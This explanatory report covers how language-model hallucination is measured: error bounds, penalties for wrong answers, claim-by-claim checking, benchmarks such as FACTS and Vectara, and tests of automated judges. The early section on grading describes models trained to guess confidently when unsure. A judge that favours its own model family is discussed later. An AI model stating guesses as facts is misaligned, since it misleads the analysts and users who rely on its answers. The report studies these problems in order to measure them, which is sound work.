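In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The researchers argue that learning to imitate text makes some errors of this kind unavoidable at first, and that the usual way of grading models then discourages developers from removing them.

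Their argument begins with a quiz. Half of the statements in it are valid ones drawn from the training text, which they assume contains no errors. The other half are plausible false statements picked at random. A model can take this quiz even if nobody has trained it to judge truth, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are |E| possible false statements, the rule is to call a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

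err ≥ 2 × err_quiz − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes a false statement, err_quiz is the share of the quiz it gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration in a narrow sense, as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and those statements' share of the training text.

The proof considers the two ways of failing the quiz separately. If the model puts a false statement above the cut-off, then by definition it writes that statement with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the more false statements it puts there, the more often it will write one. The other failure is putting valid statements below the cut-off. Suppose those statements make up 30 per cent of the training text. The model must then give about 30 per cent of its own probability, within δ, to statements below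 the cut-off. Each valid statement there gets at most 1/|E|, so together they get at most |V|/|E|, and the rest must go to false statements. The factor of 2 arises because valid and false statements each make up half of the quiz.

Birthdays show how strong the bound can be. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.3 per cent, if we ignore replies such as "I don't know". If a model got 20 per cent of a birthday quiz wrong and δ were 2 per cent, it would write false birthdays at least 2 × 20 − 0.3 − 2, or about 38 per cent, of the time. A model can't work out a birthday from other facts, as it can a spelling, so it must have seen the date often enough to learn it. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong immediately after this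 training.

The bound doesn't prove that every language model has to hallucinate. A model that always says "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and this is consistent with the bound because the model's output is so unlike its training text that δ is large. After a model has learned from text, developers can also train it to abstain, and the second half of the argument is about why they haven't done so more thoroughly.

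Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than an abstention earns. Kalai and colleagues imagine a model that always signals when it is unsure and an otherwise identical one that guesses instead. The guessing model will score higher, so a developer who picks the model with the best test results will pick the one that guesses.

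### Choosing the penalty

A penalty for wrong answers removes this advantage. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses k points. A model whose answer has a probability q of being correct can expect to score:

q − k(1 − q)

This is above zero only when q is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the evaluator sets k/(1 + k) equal to t, which gives k = t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50 per cent, 3 for 75 per cent, 9 for 90 per cent and 99 for 99 per cent. Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to state the threshold and the penalty in the test instructions, so that every model answers under the same known rule.

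An office can work out the penalty for a wrong answer from the time its analysts save and lose. If a correct answer saves an analyst 20 minutes and a wrong one takes her an hour to find and repair, the penalty is 3 points for every point a correct answer earns, and the model should answer only when it is at least 75 per cent sure.

AA-Omniscience has a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, so a model gets its best score by answering whenever it is more than 50 per cent sure. That threshold is low for analysis. The instruction to answer only if confident, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, also doesn't specify a level of confidence. A model that took it to mean 90 per cent would decline many questions where answering would have raised its expected score.

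With a penalty of 9, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 108 = −29, which is worse than leaving the whole test blank. This score may be a little too low, because the model might have declined more questions if the prompt had stated the penalty. An office that needs 90 per cent confidence should state the penalty in the prompt and rerun the test.

### Objections and later tests

Kalai and colleagues don't think more hallucination tests will solve the problem, because developers will still care about the many tests that reward guessing. The current Intelligence Index gives some support to this view. The hallucination rate makes up only 5 per cent of the index, while 10 per cent comes from HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions. Models have to state their confidence in each answer, but the HLE-Diamond score depends only on whether the answer is right, so a model loses nothing by guessing.

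The models released in 2026 differ in how readily they decline to answer. The Gemini 4 results suggest that developers can train a model to decline most of the questions it would get wrong, as the theory allows. Anthropic's models had been declining less often. Fable 5.1 attempted more questions than Fable 5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* attributed Opus 5's 50 per cent hallucination rate to its answering more often when uncertain. Test scores may not be the main reason for this, since customers may prefer a service that always answers. If so, changing how tests are scored would help less than Kalai and colleagues hope.

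A different objection is that models make false statements even when they have the relevant facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models a description that fitted two similar scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one out, and asked which scientist was meant. They also asked about the relevant facts separately. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 per cent when the models had to answer with just a name. In many cases the model chose the wrong scientist despite answering the separate questions correctly.

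Hu and colleagues found similar mistakes in everyday situations. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. On 500 questions of this type, the Gemini model made 18 mistakes, the GPT model 44, the Claude model 81 and the DeepSeek model 182. They think that a common association, such as short distances with walking, can outweigh the detail that determines the right answer.

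These results are consistent with the lower bound, which covers any statement that a model misjudges. Kalai and colleagues include mistakes that don't come from missing facts, such as DeepSeek-V3 answering 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". But these results do raise a doubt about the penalty as a remedy. It encourages a model to decline when it is unsure, and a model that has followed a misleading association may not be unsure. Hu and colleagues made the models choose between two options, so their tests can't show how many of the mistakes would have become abstentions.

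### When the model can search

Many analysts use models that can search the web or the office's own files, but AA-Omniscience tests models without these tools. Jackson and colleagues argue that memory still matters, because a model that doesn't recognise an acronym may search for the wrong thing. They also argue that a model that is bad at predicting which questions it can answer from memory will skip necessary searches and run unnecessary ones.

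If a system searches only when the model would otherwise abstain, the abstention rate can matter more than accuracy. Fable 5.1 abstained on 6.6 per cent of the questions, so a search that found the correct answer 90 per cent of the time would raise its share of correct answers from 67 to about 73 per cent. The system would never look up the 24 per cent that the model got wrong. A hypothetical model with an accuracy of only 40 per cent but a hallucination rate of 4 per cent would do better. If it gave no partially correct answers, it would get 2.4 per cent of the questions wrong and abstain on 57.6 per cent. The same search would raise its share of correct answers to about 92 per cent. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues suggest that Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had an accuracy of 16 per cent but a fairly low hallucination rate, may suit systems with search.

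Real systems may not work this way, since some search on every question and a model may use different confidence levels for deciding when to search and when to abstain. An evaluator can test how a system behaves by running the same questions with search off, available and required. When search is available, she should check the log to see whether the model searched on the questions it got wrong from memory. She should also include the questions with no answer in the file, because a model that has learned to guess may do so again when its search finds nothing.

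## Checking long answers against documents

A grader can give a closed-book answer a single mark, but a report that a model writes from documents may contain 20 claims, and a single mark doesn't show which are unsupported. Evaluators therefore break the report into claims and check each one against the documents.

### Splitting a report into claims

The evaluator, or a language model working for her, first splits each sentence into claims that each carry one piece of information. She then rewrites every claim so that someone who hasn't read the report can understand it, for example by replacing "it" with the name of the plant. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) calls these steps decomposition and decontextualisation, and points out that the second, unlike the first, adds to the text. Next she looks in the file for passages that bear on each claim and labels the claim supported, contradicted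 or not found. Finally she counts the labels.

Suppose a model writes this about the invented Norvik plant: "The Norvik plant stopped making ammonia on 14 March because of a strike. Its owner, Halden Energy, has probably closed it for good." The file contains a port bulletin recording that the plant stopped on 14 March when its gas supply failed, a union newsletter mentioning a one-day strike there in January, and a company register listing Halden Energy as the owner. Nothing in the file is about permanent closure. Here are two ways to split the passage.

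| Careful split | Label | Careless split | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Norvik plant stopped making ammonia on 14 March | Supported | There is a plant at Norvik | Supported |
| A strike caused the Norvik plant to stop making ammonia | Contradicted | The Norvik plant made ammonia | Supported |
| Halden Energy owns the Norvik plant | Supported | The Norvik plant stopped making ammonia on 14 March | Supported |
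| Halden Energy has probably closed the Norvik plant for good | Not found | There was a strike at the Norvik plant | Supported |
| | | Halden Energy owns the Norvik plant | Supported |
| | | Halden Energy has probably closed the Norvik plant for good | Not found |
| **Share supported** | **2 ÷ 4 = 50%** | **Share supported** | **5 ÷ 6 = 83%** |

The passage is the same in both cases. The careless split drops the word "because", which contained the error, and that alone raises the score from 50 to 75 per cent. Two trivial claims then raise it to 83. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports the same effect in real tests, where trivial claims can easily inflate the share supported. The missing causal claim matters more to an analyst, because a reviewer working from the careless list would never look into the strike.

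Rewriting can also change the result. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that a splitter may turn a false claim into a true one, giving the model credit for something it didn't write. *TriQua* (2026) compared several splitting methods and found that VeriScore was the best at producing claims that stood alone, but that the original text supported fewer of its claims, apparently because VeriScore sometimes added information that wasn't in the text. In the Norvik case, a rewriter that took the year from the bulletin and added it to "14 March" would credit the model with a more precise date than it gave.

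Good models seem to split simple text into claims accurately. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. One claim misstated the response, and another 13 needed the surrounding text to make sense. But the responses were biographies and answers on other encyclopaedic topics, and analytic writing has more causes and hedges that a model could drop. An office can repeat the check on its own reports in an afternoon. It should tell the model to keep every "because", "probably" and "according to", and look for claims that the model left out.

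A claim marked "not found" needs its own check, since the search may have missed the right page. The grader can read all of a short file, but for a long one somebody should search by hand for a sample of these claims.

Splitting helps most when sentences are complicated. In *CREDENCE* (2026), it raised an automated checker's accuracy by 25.8 percentage points on a set of complex scientific claims and by 0.2 points on a set of claims that were already simple. A different splitting method often improved accuracy too, but it made the checker worse at ranking true claims above false ones. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* cites a finding that splitting helps weak checkers more than strong ones, so an office with a strong checker should test whether whole sentences work as well.

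The evaluator also needs a rule for combining several labels into one verdict. *CREDENCE* describes two, a majority vote and a stricter rule under which one refuted claim refutes the whole sentence. Suppose a model writes that a ship left Busan on 3 May carrying centrifuges. The port and date match the file, but the file lists the cargo as grain. A majority vote would pass the sentence by two claims to one despite the wrong cargo, so only the stricter rule is safe for analysis.

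### Precision and completeness

This method became popular with FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023. They asked models for biographies, split them into "atomic facts" and checked each fact against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 58 per cent of the facts from the version of ChatGPT they tested. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind published SAFE, which uses a language model to split answers into facts and check each one with Google searches. The steps are the same when the evidence is a client's contracts or a folder of cables.

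FActScore measures precision, the share of a model's claims that the evidence supports. A model can raise its precision by leaving out anything difficult. Wei and colleagues therefore added a measure of recall, meaning how much of what the reader wanted the answer supplies. If S claims are supported, N are not, and the reader wants K supported facts, then:

precision = S ÷ (S + N)

recall = S ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

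F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

When K is 20, an answer with four claims, all supported, has a precision of 100 per cent but a recall of only 20 per cent, so its F1@K is 33 per cent. An answer with 20 claims, of which 18 are supported, scores 90 per cent on all three measures. But it contains two errors, so whether it is better than the short answer depends on how much harm those errors would do.

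F1@K counts any supported claim towards K, even a trivial one, so twenty statements like "there is a plant at Norvik" would earn full marks. A list of required facts, written by specialists before the test, prevents this.

Google's FACTS suite, a group of four tests, uses such lists for questions about images. Annotators listed the essential facts for each question (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*). To pass, a response must cover the essential facts and contradict nothing. One question shows a Mexican locomotive and asks what it is and when it was introduced. The response identified the locomotive but gave the wrong year, so it covered one essential fact and contradicted the other. When Cheng and colleagues checked the automated grader, they required a response to cover only half of the essential facts. That threshold is too low for a report where the missing half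 might include a fact that would change a decision.

On these questions, GPT-5 mini avoided contradictions most often, in 65.1 per cent of its responses, but covered the essential facts in only 58.8 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro had the best coverage, at 68.4 per cent, and avoided contradictions in 57.3 per cent. A buyer who looked only at contradictions would have chosen GPT-5 mini, although Gemini 3 Pro met both requirements more often, in 46.1 per cent of its responses compared with 41.5 per cent.

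### FACTS Grounding and the Vectara leaderboard

FACTS Grounding is the part of the suite closest to analysts' work. It has 860 public examples and 859 private ones, according to Google DeepMind (2024). Each gives the model a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to use only that document. The documents come from fields such as finance, medicine and law. The request writers avoided anything that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning, so the test is easier in that respect than most analysis.

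Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, grade each response. One unsupported claim is enough to fail it. The graders also fail responses that don't properly address the request. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports this response, but the response doesn't explain why revenue fell. The second rule catches the emptiest answers, but a response that gave two of four reasons might well pass, because the graders have no list of required facts for this test.

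Google DeepMind (2025) announced the full FACTS suite in December 2025. Kaggle, a Google company that hosts data science competitions, keeps the private questions and runs the tests. The overall FACTS score averages the scores for grounding, closed-book questions, web search and questions about images, which hides large differences between them. Some of the launch results for grounding and closed-book questions are below.

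| Model | Passed with a document | Correct from memory |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| **GPT-5** | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| **Claude 4.5 Opus** | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| **GPT-5.1** | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| **o3** | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Across all 15 models that Cheng and colleagues listed, the rank correlation between the two columns is only about 0.28, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. OpenAI's o3 came fourth when answering from memory and second to last when answering with a document. Newer versions weren't always better, since GPT-5.1 did much worse than GPT-5 on both tests. The leaders had changed by March 2026, when Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on AI evaluation, reported that GPT-5.2 led when answering with a document, at 76.2 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led when answering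 from memory, at 78.9 per cent.

A model does well on a closed-book test by having stored many facts, and on a grounded test by keeping to the document, even when it remembers something else. Models that answer readily from memory may also add remembered facts to their summaries, though this can't fully explain the grounding scores. It would fit o3, which declined only 1.9 per cent of the closed-book questions, but Gemini 3 Pro declined even fewer and still came fourth on grounding.

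The other well-known test comes from Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations. The current version, which replaced an easier one in November 2025, has 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, about half of them technical or otherwise complex. The model has to summarise each article in no more than a fifth of its length, without drawing inferences or using its own knowledge. Vectara's detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. The rate excludes refusals, but Vectara also publishes an answer rate, and its launch chart included only models that had answered at least 95 per cent of the time.

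At launch, the small, cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6 per cent, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10 per cent. In August 2026, Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* listed a model from Ant Group as the new leader, at 1.8 per cent, and OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano at 3.1 per cent. The best rate on the old version was 0.7 per cent, but Vectara warns against comparing results between the two versions.

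Gemini 3 Pro failed on 13.6 per cent of Vectara's articles and 31 per cent of Google's requests, partly because the two tests define failure differently. Vectara excludes refusals from its rate, while FACTS counts them as failures. If a model refuses 5 requests in 100 and makes an error in 5 of the other 95, its failure rate is 5.3 per cent under Vectara's method and 10 per cent under FACTS. FACTS also fails vague answers, which Vectara's method accepts if they are accurate. The two tests use different graders too, and each grader makes its own mistakes.

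Summary length probably affects the scores as well. If each claim has a 0.5 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a summary with 5 claims contains an error 2.5 per cent of the time and one with 20 claims 9.5 per cent. A model that writes short summaries will therefore look better on Vectara's leaderboard than an equally careful model that writes long ones. Vectara publishes each model's average summary length, which helps readers allow for this, but the leaderboard doesn't measure whether a summary includes the important points. The instruction not to infer may also count against models that reason at length before they answer. An office that wants faithful short summaries will still find Vectara's ranking useful. FACTS Grounding is a closer match for longer reports, but neither test has a model combine conflicting documents.

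### Error rates in legal, medical and financial work

*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, is the best-known study of a professional tool. It tested legal research tools that use retrieval and that vendors had advertised as avoiding hallucinations. The researchers wrote just over 200 questions, including some with false premises and some whose answers depended on the jurisdiction or had recently changed. They finalized the questions before testing and graded the answers by hand. They counted a response as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support its claim.

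Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17 per cent of questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33 per cent, and GPT-4 without a legal database on 43 per cent. Retrieval helped, but much less than the advertising suggested. Lexis+ AI answered about 65 per cent of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI answered only about 20 per cent accurately and gave incomplete answers to most of the rest. Excluding incomplete answers, Lexis+ AI hallucinated about a fifth of the time and Ask Practical Law AI nearly half.

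These figures describe products from 2024, and the models and the databases around them have changed since, but court cases show that the problem has continued. According to Dilmegani, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin listed 1,598 court cases involving AI hallucinations by June 2026 and was growing by about eight a day. Judges have made such errors too. In July 2025 a federal judge in Mississippi issued an order that misnamed parties and cited a case that didn't exist, after his clerk had used the AI search service Perplexity to draft it. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the database, because the number of filings lawyers prepared with AI is unknown, and the count will rise as more lawyers use AI and more opponents check their filings.

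Errors in the source material are a separate danger. Dilmegani summarises a 2025 medical study that gave models 300 simulated patient cases, each containing one made-up detail. The models hallucinated in 65.9 per cent of cases. An instruction to use only validated information and admit uncertainty cut the rate to 44.2 per cent. GPT-4o did best, and its rate fell from 53 to 23 per cent. All of the models tested are now old.

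Dilmegani's own test, HALC-Bench, measures how models respond when a financial document doesn't contain the figure a question assumes. Each of its 204 questions makes a claim about a company, such as that DocuSign reported carbon emissions of 8,700 tonnes for a particular quarter. The transcript of the company's earnings call never mentions the subject, but it is surrounded by a large amount of text, much of it from other companies that do report similar figures. The only correct reply is that the transcript doesn't mention the figure. A model that says the figure is wrong also fails, because that implies it found a different one.

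GPT-5.5 scored 98.1 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6, Claude Opus 4.8 81.4 and GPT-5.4 mini 33.3. GPT-5.5 made four mistakes and Gemini 3.1 Pro made seven, a difference too small to rank them. Claude Fable 5 got everything right, but it searched the text as a file using Anthropic's Claude Code, while the others had to read it all at once. Its perfect score is therefore evidence about the model and search tool together. Their combined error rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent if the questions are independent, and higher if they aren't, which seems likely with only 14 transcripts.

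A larger flaw is that "not mentioned" is the right reply to every question. An office that copies the design should add questions about figures the transcript does contain, and score them separately. The result from GPT-5.4 mini is still useful, because an office might well pick a small model to read thousands of filings cheaply, and two times out of three this one wrongly implied that it had found a figure.

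None of these tests shows whether the finished work leads to better judgments. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) comes closer by studying equity research reports, in which brokerage analysts forecast companies' earnings. In December 2023, the data company FactSet added an AI tool called Mercury to its platform at no extra charge. The study compared reports that cited FactSet with reports that relied on other platforms, before and after that date, using 46,853 report-company pairs.

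After the change, the FactSet reports used 26 per cent more distinct sources, covered 24 per cent more topics and applied 21 per cent more analytical methods. They also came out sooner after earnings announcements. But the relative accuracy of their forecasts fell, with the decline concentrated among analysts who covered complex portfolios, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. A statistical model forecasting from the same inputs showed no such decline, which suggests that the information was sound and the analysts had too little time to digest it.

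The researchers could see which reports cited FactSet but not which analysts had used Mercury, and they didn't measure hallucination. They found no similar change among users of Bloomberg and two other platforms, which makes an industry-wide trend an unlikely explanation. If they are right, a longer list of supported facts can make a report worse for a busy reader. That is another reason to measure completeness against a short list of facts the decision requires, and to give no credit for other facts.

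## Testing the automated judge

Language models graded the outputs behind most of the rates in the last two sections, because human grading is slow and expensive. If an expert needs five minutes to check a claim, 1,000 claims will take 83 hours, and a new model may come out before the work is done. An automated judge, which is a language model or classifier that grades another model's output, can do the same work overnight for a few dollars. But its mistakes affect the published rate, so an office has to test the judge before relying on it.

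### Labelling a sample

The evaluator gives experts a random sample of claims, with the same documents and definition of an error that the judge was given. She hides the judge's verdicts, because people who have seen a verdict tend to agree with it. At least two experts label each claim independently, and another settles any disagreements. She calculates the judge's sensitivity, the share of real errors it flags, and its specificity, the share of sound claims it passes.

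A judge can agree with the experts on most claims and still miss every false one. If 5 per cent of claims are false, a judge that passes every claim agrees with the experts on 95 per cent of them. Agreement between experts can also be high by chance. Two experts who each flagged 5 per cent of claims at random would agree on 90.5 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If two experts each flag 5 per cent of claims and agree on 97 per cent, kappa is (97 − 90.5) ÷ (100 − 90.5), or about 0.68.

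For *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students labelled 200 claims from the FActScore biographies and agreed on 73 per cent. A small OpenAI model agreed with one student on 76.5 per cent and with the other on 77 per cent, and the researchers concluded that it performed as well as a person. That may be true, but one of the students must be wrong about each claim they disagreed on, so their average error rate is at least 13.5 per cent. Labels with that many errors can't be used to measure a judge's accuracy to within a few points.

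Short answers are easier to grade. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a Gemini grader and a GPT-5 grader agreed on 98.2 per cent of 4,160 answers. Switching graders would therefore hardly change the results, though both could be wrong about the same answers.

### Correcting the rate

Suppose a judge flags 8 per cent of a batch of 10,000 claims, and the experts' labels show a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 96 per cent. The flagged claims are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

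flagged share = sensitivity × error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − error rate)

Solving for the error rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

error rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge flags 8 per cent of 10,000 claims, and it catches 80 per cent of false claims and passes 96 per cent of sound ones, the estimated true error rate is (0.08 + 0.96 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.96 − 1), or about 5.3 per cent. Of roughly 526 false claims, the judge catches 421 and misses 105. It also flags 379 sound claims, so only about half of the 800 flagged claims are real errors. That share falls quickly as errors become rarer.

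| True error rate | Share the judge flags | Flagged claims that are real errors |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 11.6% | 69% |
| **5.3%** | 8.0% | 53% |
| **2%** | 5.5% | 29% |
| **1%** | 4.8% | 17% |
| **0.1%** | 4.1% | 2% |

If a developer cut the error rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent, the share of claims the judge flags would fall only from 4.8 to 4.1 per cent. Reviewers would then read about 50 flagged claims to find one real error. When errors are common, the judge understates the error rate, because the errors it misses outnumber the correct claims it wrongly flags. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to find the error rate at which these two kinds of mistake balance, which for this judge is about 17 per cent.

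*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is for a poor judge. If sensitivity and specificity are both 55 per cent, the denominator is 0.1, and a one-point error in the flagged share becomes a ten-point error in the result. The result can also be negative, as it would be if this section's judge flagged less than 4 per cent of claims. This usually means that the estimated specificity is wrong for that batch.

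A reported rate of zero is harder to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge used to check customer transaction agents. It caught only about a fifth of the known types of failure and reported no failures in one batch. If specificity is perfect, the formula turns a flagged share of zero into an error rate of zero, whatever the sensitivity. Human labels can still set an upper limit on the error rate. If experts have measured the judge's sensitivity at 20 per cent and it flags none of 300 independent claims, the underlying flagged share is probably below 1 per cent, so the error rate is probably below 5 per cent.

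### Combining a few expert labels with many automatic grades

An office that has automatic grades for all 10,000 claims, and can have experts label 300 of them, can use the grades and labels in several ways. The margins below are for the judge in the example and assume that the claims are independent.

| Use of the 300 labels | 95% margin around 5.3% |
|---|---|
| **Measure sensitivity and specificity, then correct the judge's rate** | ±3.2 points |
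| **Ignore the judge and use the experts' error rate** | ±2.5 points |
| **Adjust the experts' error rate using the judge's grades** | ±2.0 points |
| **Label 150 flagged and 150 passed claims, then weight the results** | ±1.7 points |

The adjustment in the third row is a method called PPI++:

estimate = experts' error rate + λ × (flagged share of the batch − flagged share of the experts' sample)

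Suppose the experts find errors in 6 per cent of their random sample, and the judge flags 9 per cent of that sample but 8 per cent of the batch. The sample probably contains slightly more bad claims than the batch, so the estimate should come down. The evaluator multiplies the difference between the judge's two rates by λ, chosen to make the margin of error as small as possible, here about 0.5. The estimate is then 6 + 0.5 × (8 − 9) = 5.5 per cent.

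The weighting method in the last row is the simplest. If 79 of the 150 flagged claims and 2 of the 150 passed claims are false, the error rate is 0.08 × 79/150 + 0.92 × 2/150, or about 5.4 per cent.

The standard correction does worse here than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found the same with real judges when they tested seven models on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers. None of the models was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat the estimate from human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

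The correction's one advantage is that an office can reuse it next month when the error rate has changed, whereas the methods in the last three rows need new labels from each batch. But reuse depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity staying the same. They may not, because if the model being judged improves, it may make subtler errors that the judge misses more often. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relied on this assumption to correct GPT-5.4's grades of 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers. In 164 pairs that people had labelled, GPT-5.4 correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers calculated their margins of error by resampling whole papers, and an office should likewise resample whole reports, because claims in the same report tend to be wrong together.

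### OpenAI's grader

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes using a grading model with web search to measure errors in answers to typical ChatGPT prompts. People independently checked claims that the grader had extracted, and agreed with it 75 per cent of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did.

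The 75 per cent agreement is hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the same card, shows that the share of incorrect claims ranges from 4.5 per cent for GPT-5's reasoning version to 12.9 per cent for GPT-4o. If the grader flags at most 12.9 per cent of claims and people flag fewer, the two can disagree on 25 per cent only if they almost never flag the same claim. The people therefore probably checked a sample with far more flagged claims than normal traffic. OpenAI didn't publish the sample's make-up, so outsiders can't work out the grader's sensitivity or specificity.

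Grader errors also affect comparisons between models. GPT-5's reasoning version had a measured error rate 65 per cent lower than that of its predecessor, o3, which was 12.7 per cent. If the grader caught 80 per cent of errors and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of sound claims for both models, the corrected rates would be 1.9 per cent for GPT-5 and 12.6 per cent for o3, a reduction of 85 per cent. If the grader was worse at catching GPT-5's errors than o3's, the real reduction could be smaller than 65 per cent.

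OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a newer agreement figure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, again used a grading model with web access. It reported error rates about 60 per cent lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on three sets of difficult prompts, but didn't compare the grading model with human graders. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the system card for the later GPT-6 Astra doesn't always explain its evaluations properly, and pointed to the internal hallucination benchmark.

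### Judging security analysts' reports

The test closest to analytic work comes from security operations centres, where analysts investigate alerts about possible cyberattacks and write reports on them. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (Okada, Oba and Yanai, 2026) compares models' ratings with practitioners' on 755 checklist items from 50 reports, 40 real and 10 written by a model. One item asks whether the report gives evidence for each observation and says where it came from. The ratings measure the quality of a report's reasoning, not whether its claims are true.

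With detailed instructions, GPT-4.1 mini's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the practitioners' and were typically off by 0.89 points on a five-point scale. With a plain prompt, the correlation was 0.65, but the ratings were typically off by 1.24 points, and the model tended to give everything high marks. An office that checked only the correlation would have missed this and passed weak reports. The choice of model mattered more than the prompt, since the small open model Gemma 3 reached a correlation of only 0.38 with the detailed instructions.

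Okada and colleagues also damaged 44 good reports, for example by deleting the reasoning behind a conclusion. The detailed method clearly identified the defect in 29, partly identified it in 9 and missed it in 6. The corresponding figures for the plain prompt were 16, 15 and 13. The researchers' main detection rate for the detailed method, 86 per cent, includes partial identifications. Without them, it is 66 per cent. They didn't report how often the method found serious faults in sound reports, though one practitioner complained that it exaggerated minor issues. All 40 real reports had concluded that the alert was harmless, so the study can't show whether a judge would notice that an analyst had dismissed a real attack.

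The method costs about 4 cents and takes just over three minutes per report, so it is cheap and fast enough to use as a first check. The Panasonic researchers' own managers spend more than 30 minutes giving feedback on a report.

### Why a judge's score depends on the test

A vendor may quote a judge's score on a public test instead of testing the judge on the customer's reports. *Mycelium*, a meta-study of such tests (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), concludes that scores from different tests often can't be compared. Some tests require the judge to decide whether a whole answer contains an error, others to check separate claims, and others to mark the exact words that are wrong. Some of the errors are real mistakes by models, while others were inserted by researchers and may be easier to spot.

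In one example, the same marked passage scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the test compares characters, words, names or sentences. People also disagree about where a marked passage should start and end. Belikova and Rykov compared annotators' markings on 154 English answers. In 22 per cent of the pairs that differed, one person had marked only part of what the other had. When they scored each annotator against the majority of the others, the average was 0.29 if the boundaries had to match exactly and 0.65 if overlapping characters counted. An automated judge that scored 0.29 on exact matching could therefore be as good as a person.

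One proposed measure gives full credit for a marking inside the annotated passage, but marking a single character in each passage earns a perfect score while covering only 3 per cent of the text. Most offices will find it simpler to label whole claims and test the judge on mistakes their own models have made.

### Biases that an average hides

A judge may favour answers from its own model family, because it shares their style and beliefs. Suppose two models, one from the judge's family and one from another, each get 5 per cent of claims wrong. The judge catches 70 per cent of the first model's errors and wrongly flags 2 per cent of its sound claims. For the second model, it catches 85 per cent of errors and wrongly flags 6 per cent of sound claims. The measured error rates will be 5.4 and about 10 per cent, even though the models are equally accurate. A single estimate of the judge's sensitivity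 and specificity can't correct this bias, so the evaluator needs to measure both for each model she compares.

OpenAI used o3 to grade both o3 and GPT-5 on two public sets of factual questions, and GPT-5's reasoning version made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. A bias towards its own answers would have helped o3, so that can't explain GPT-5's lead. It is harder to rule out that o3 missed errors that both models make, although it could check claims on the web. Using judges from different companies helps only if they make different mistakes. Two judges that each miss 20 per cent of errors together miss 4 per cent if their misses are independent, but 20 per cent if they miss the same ones.

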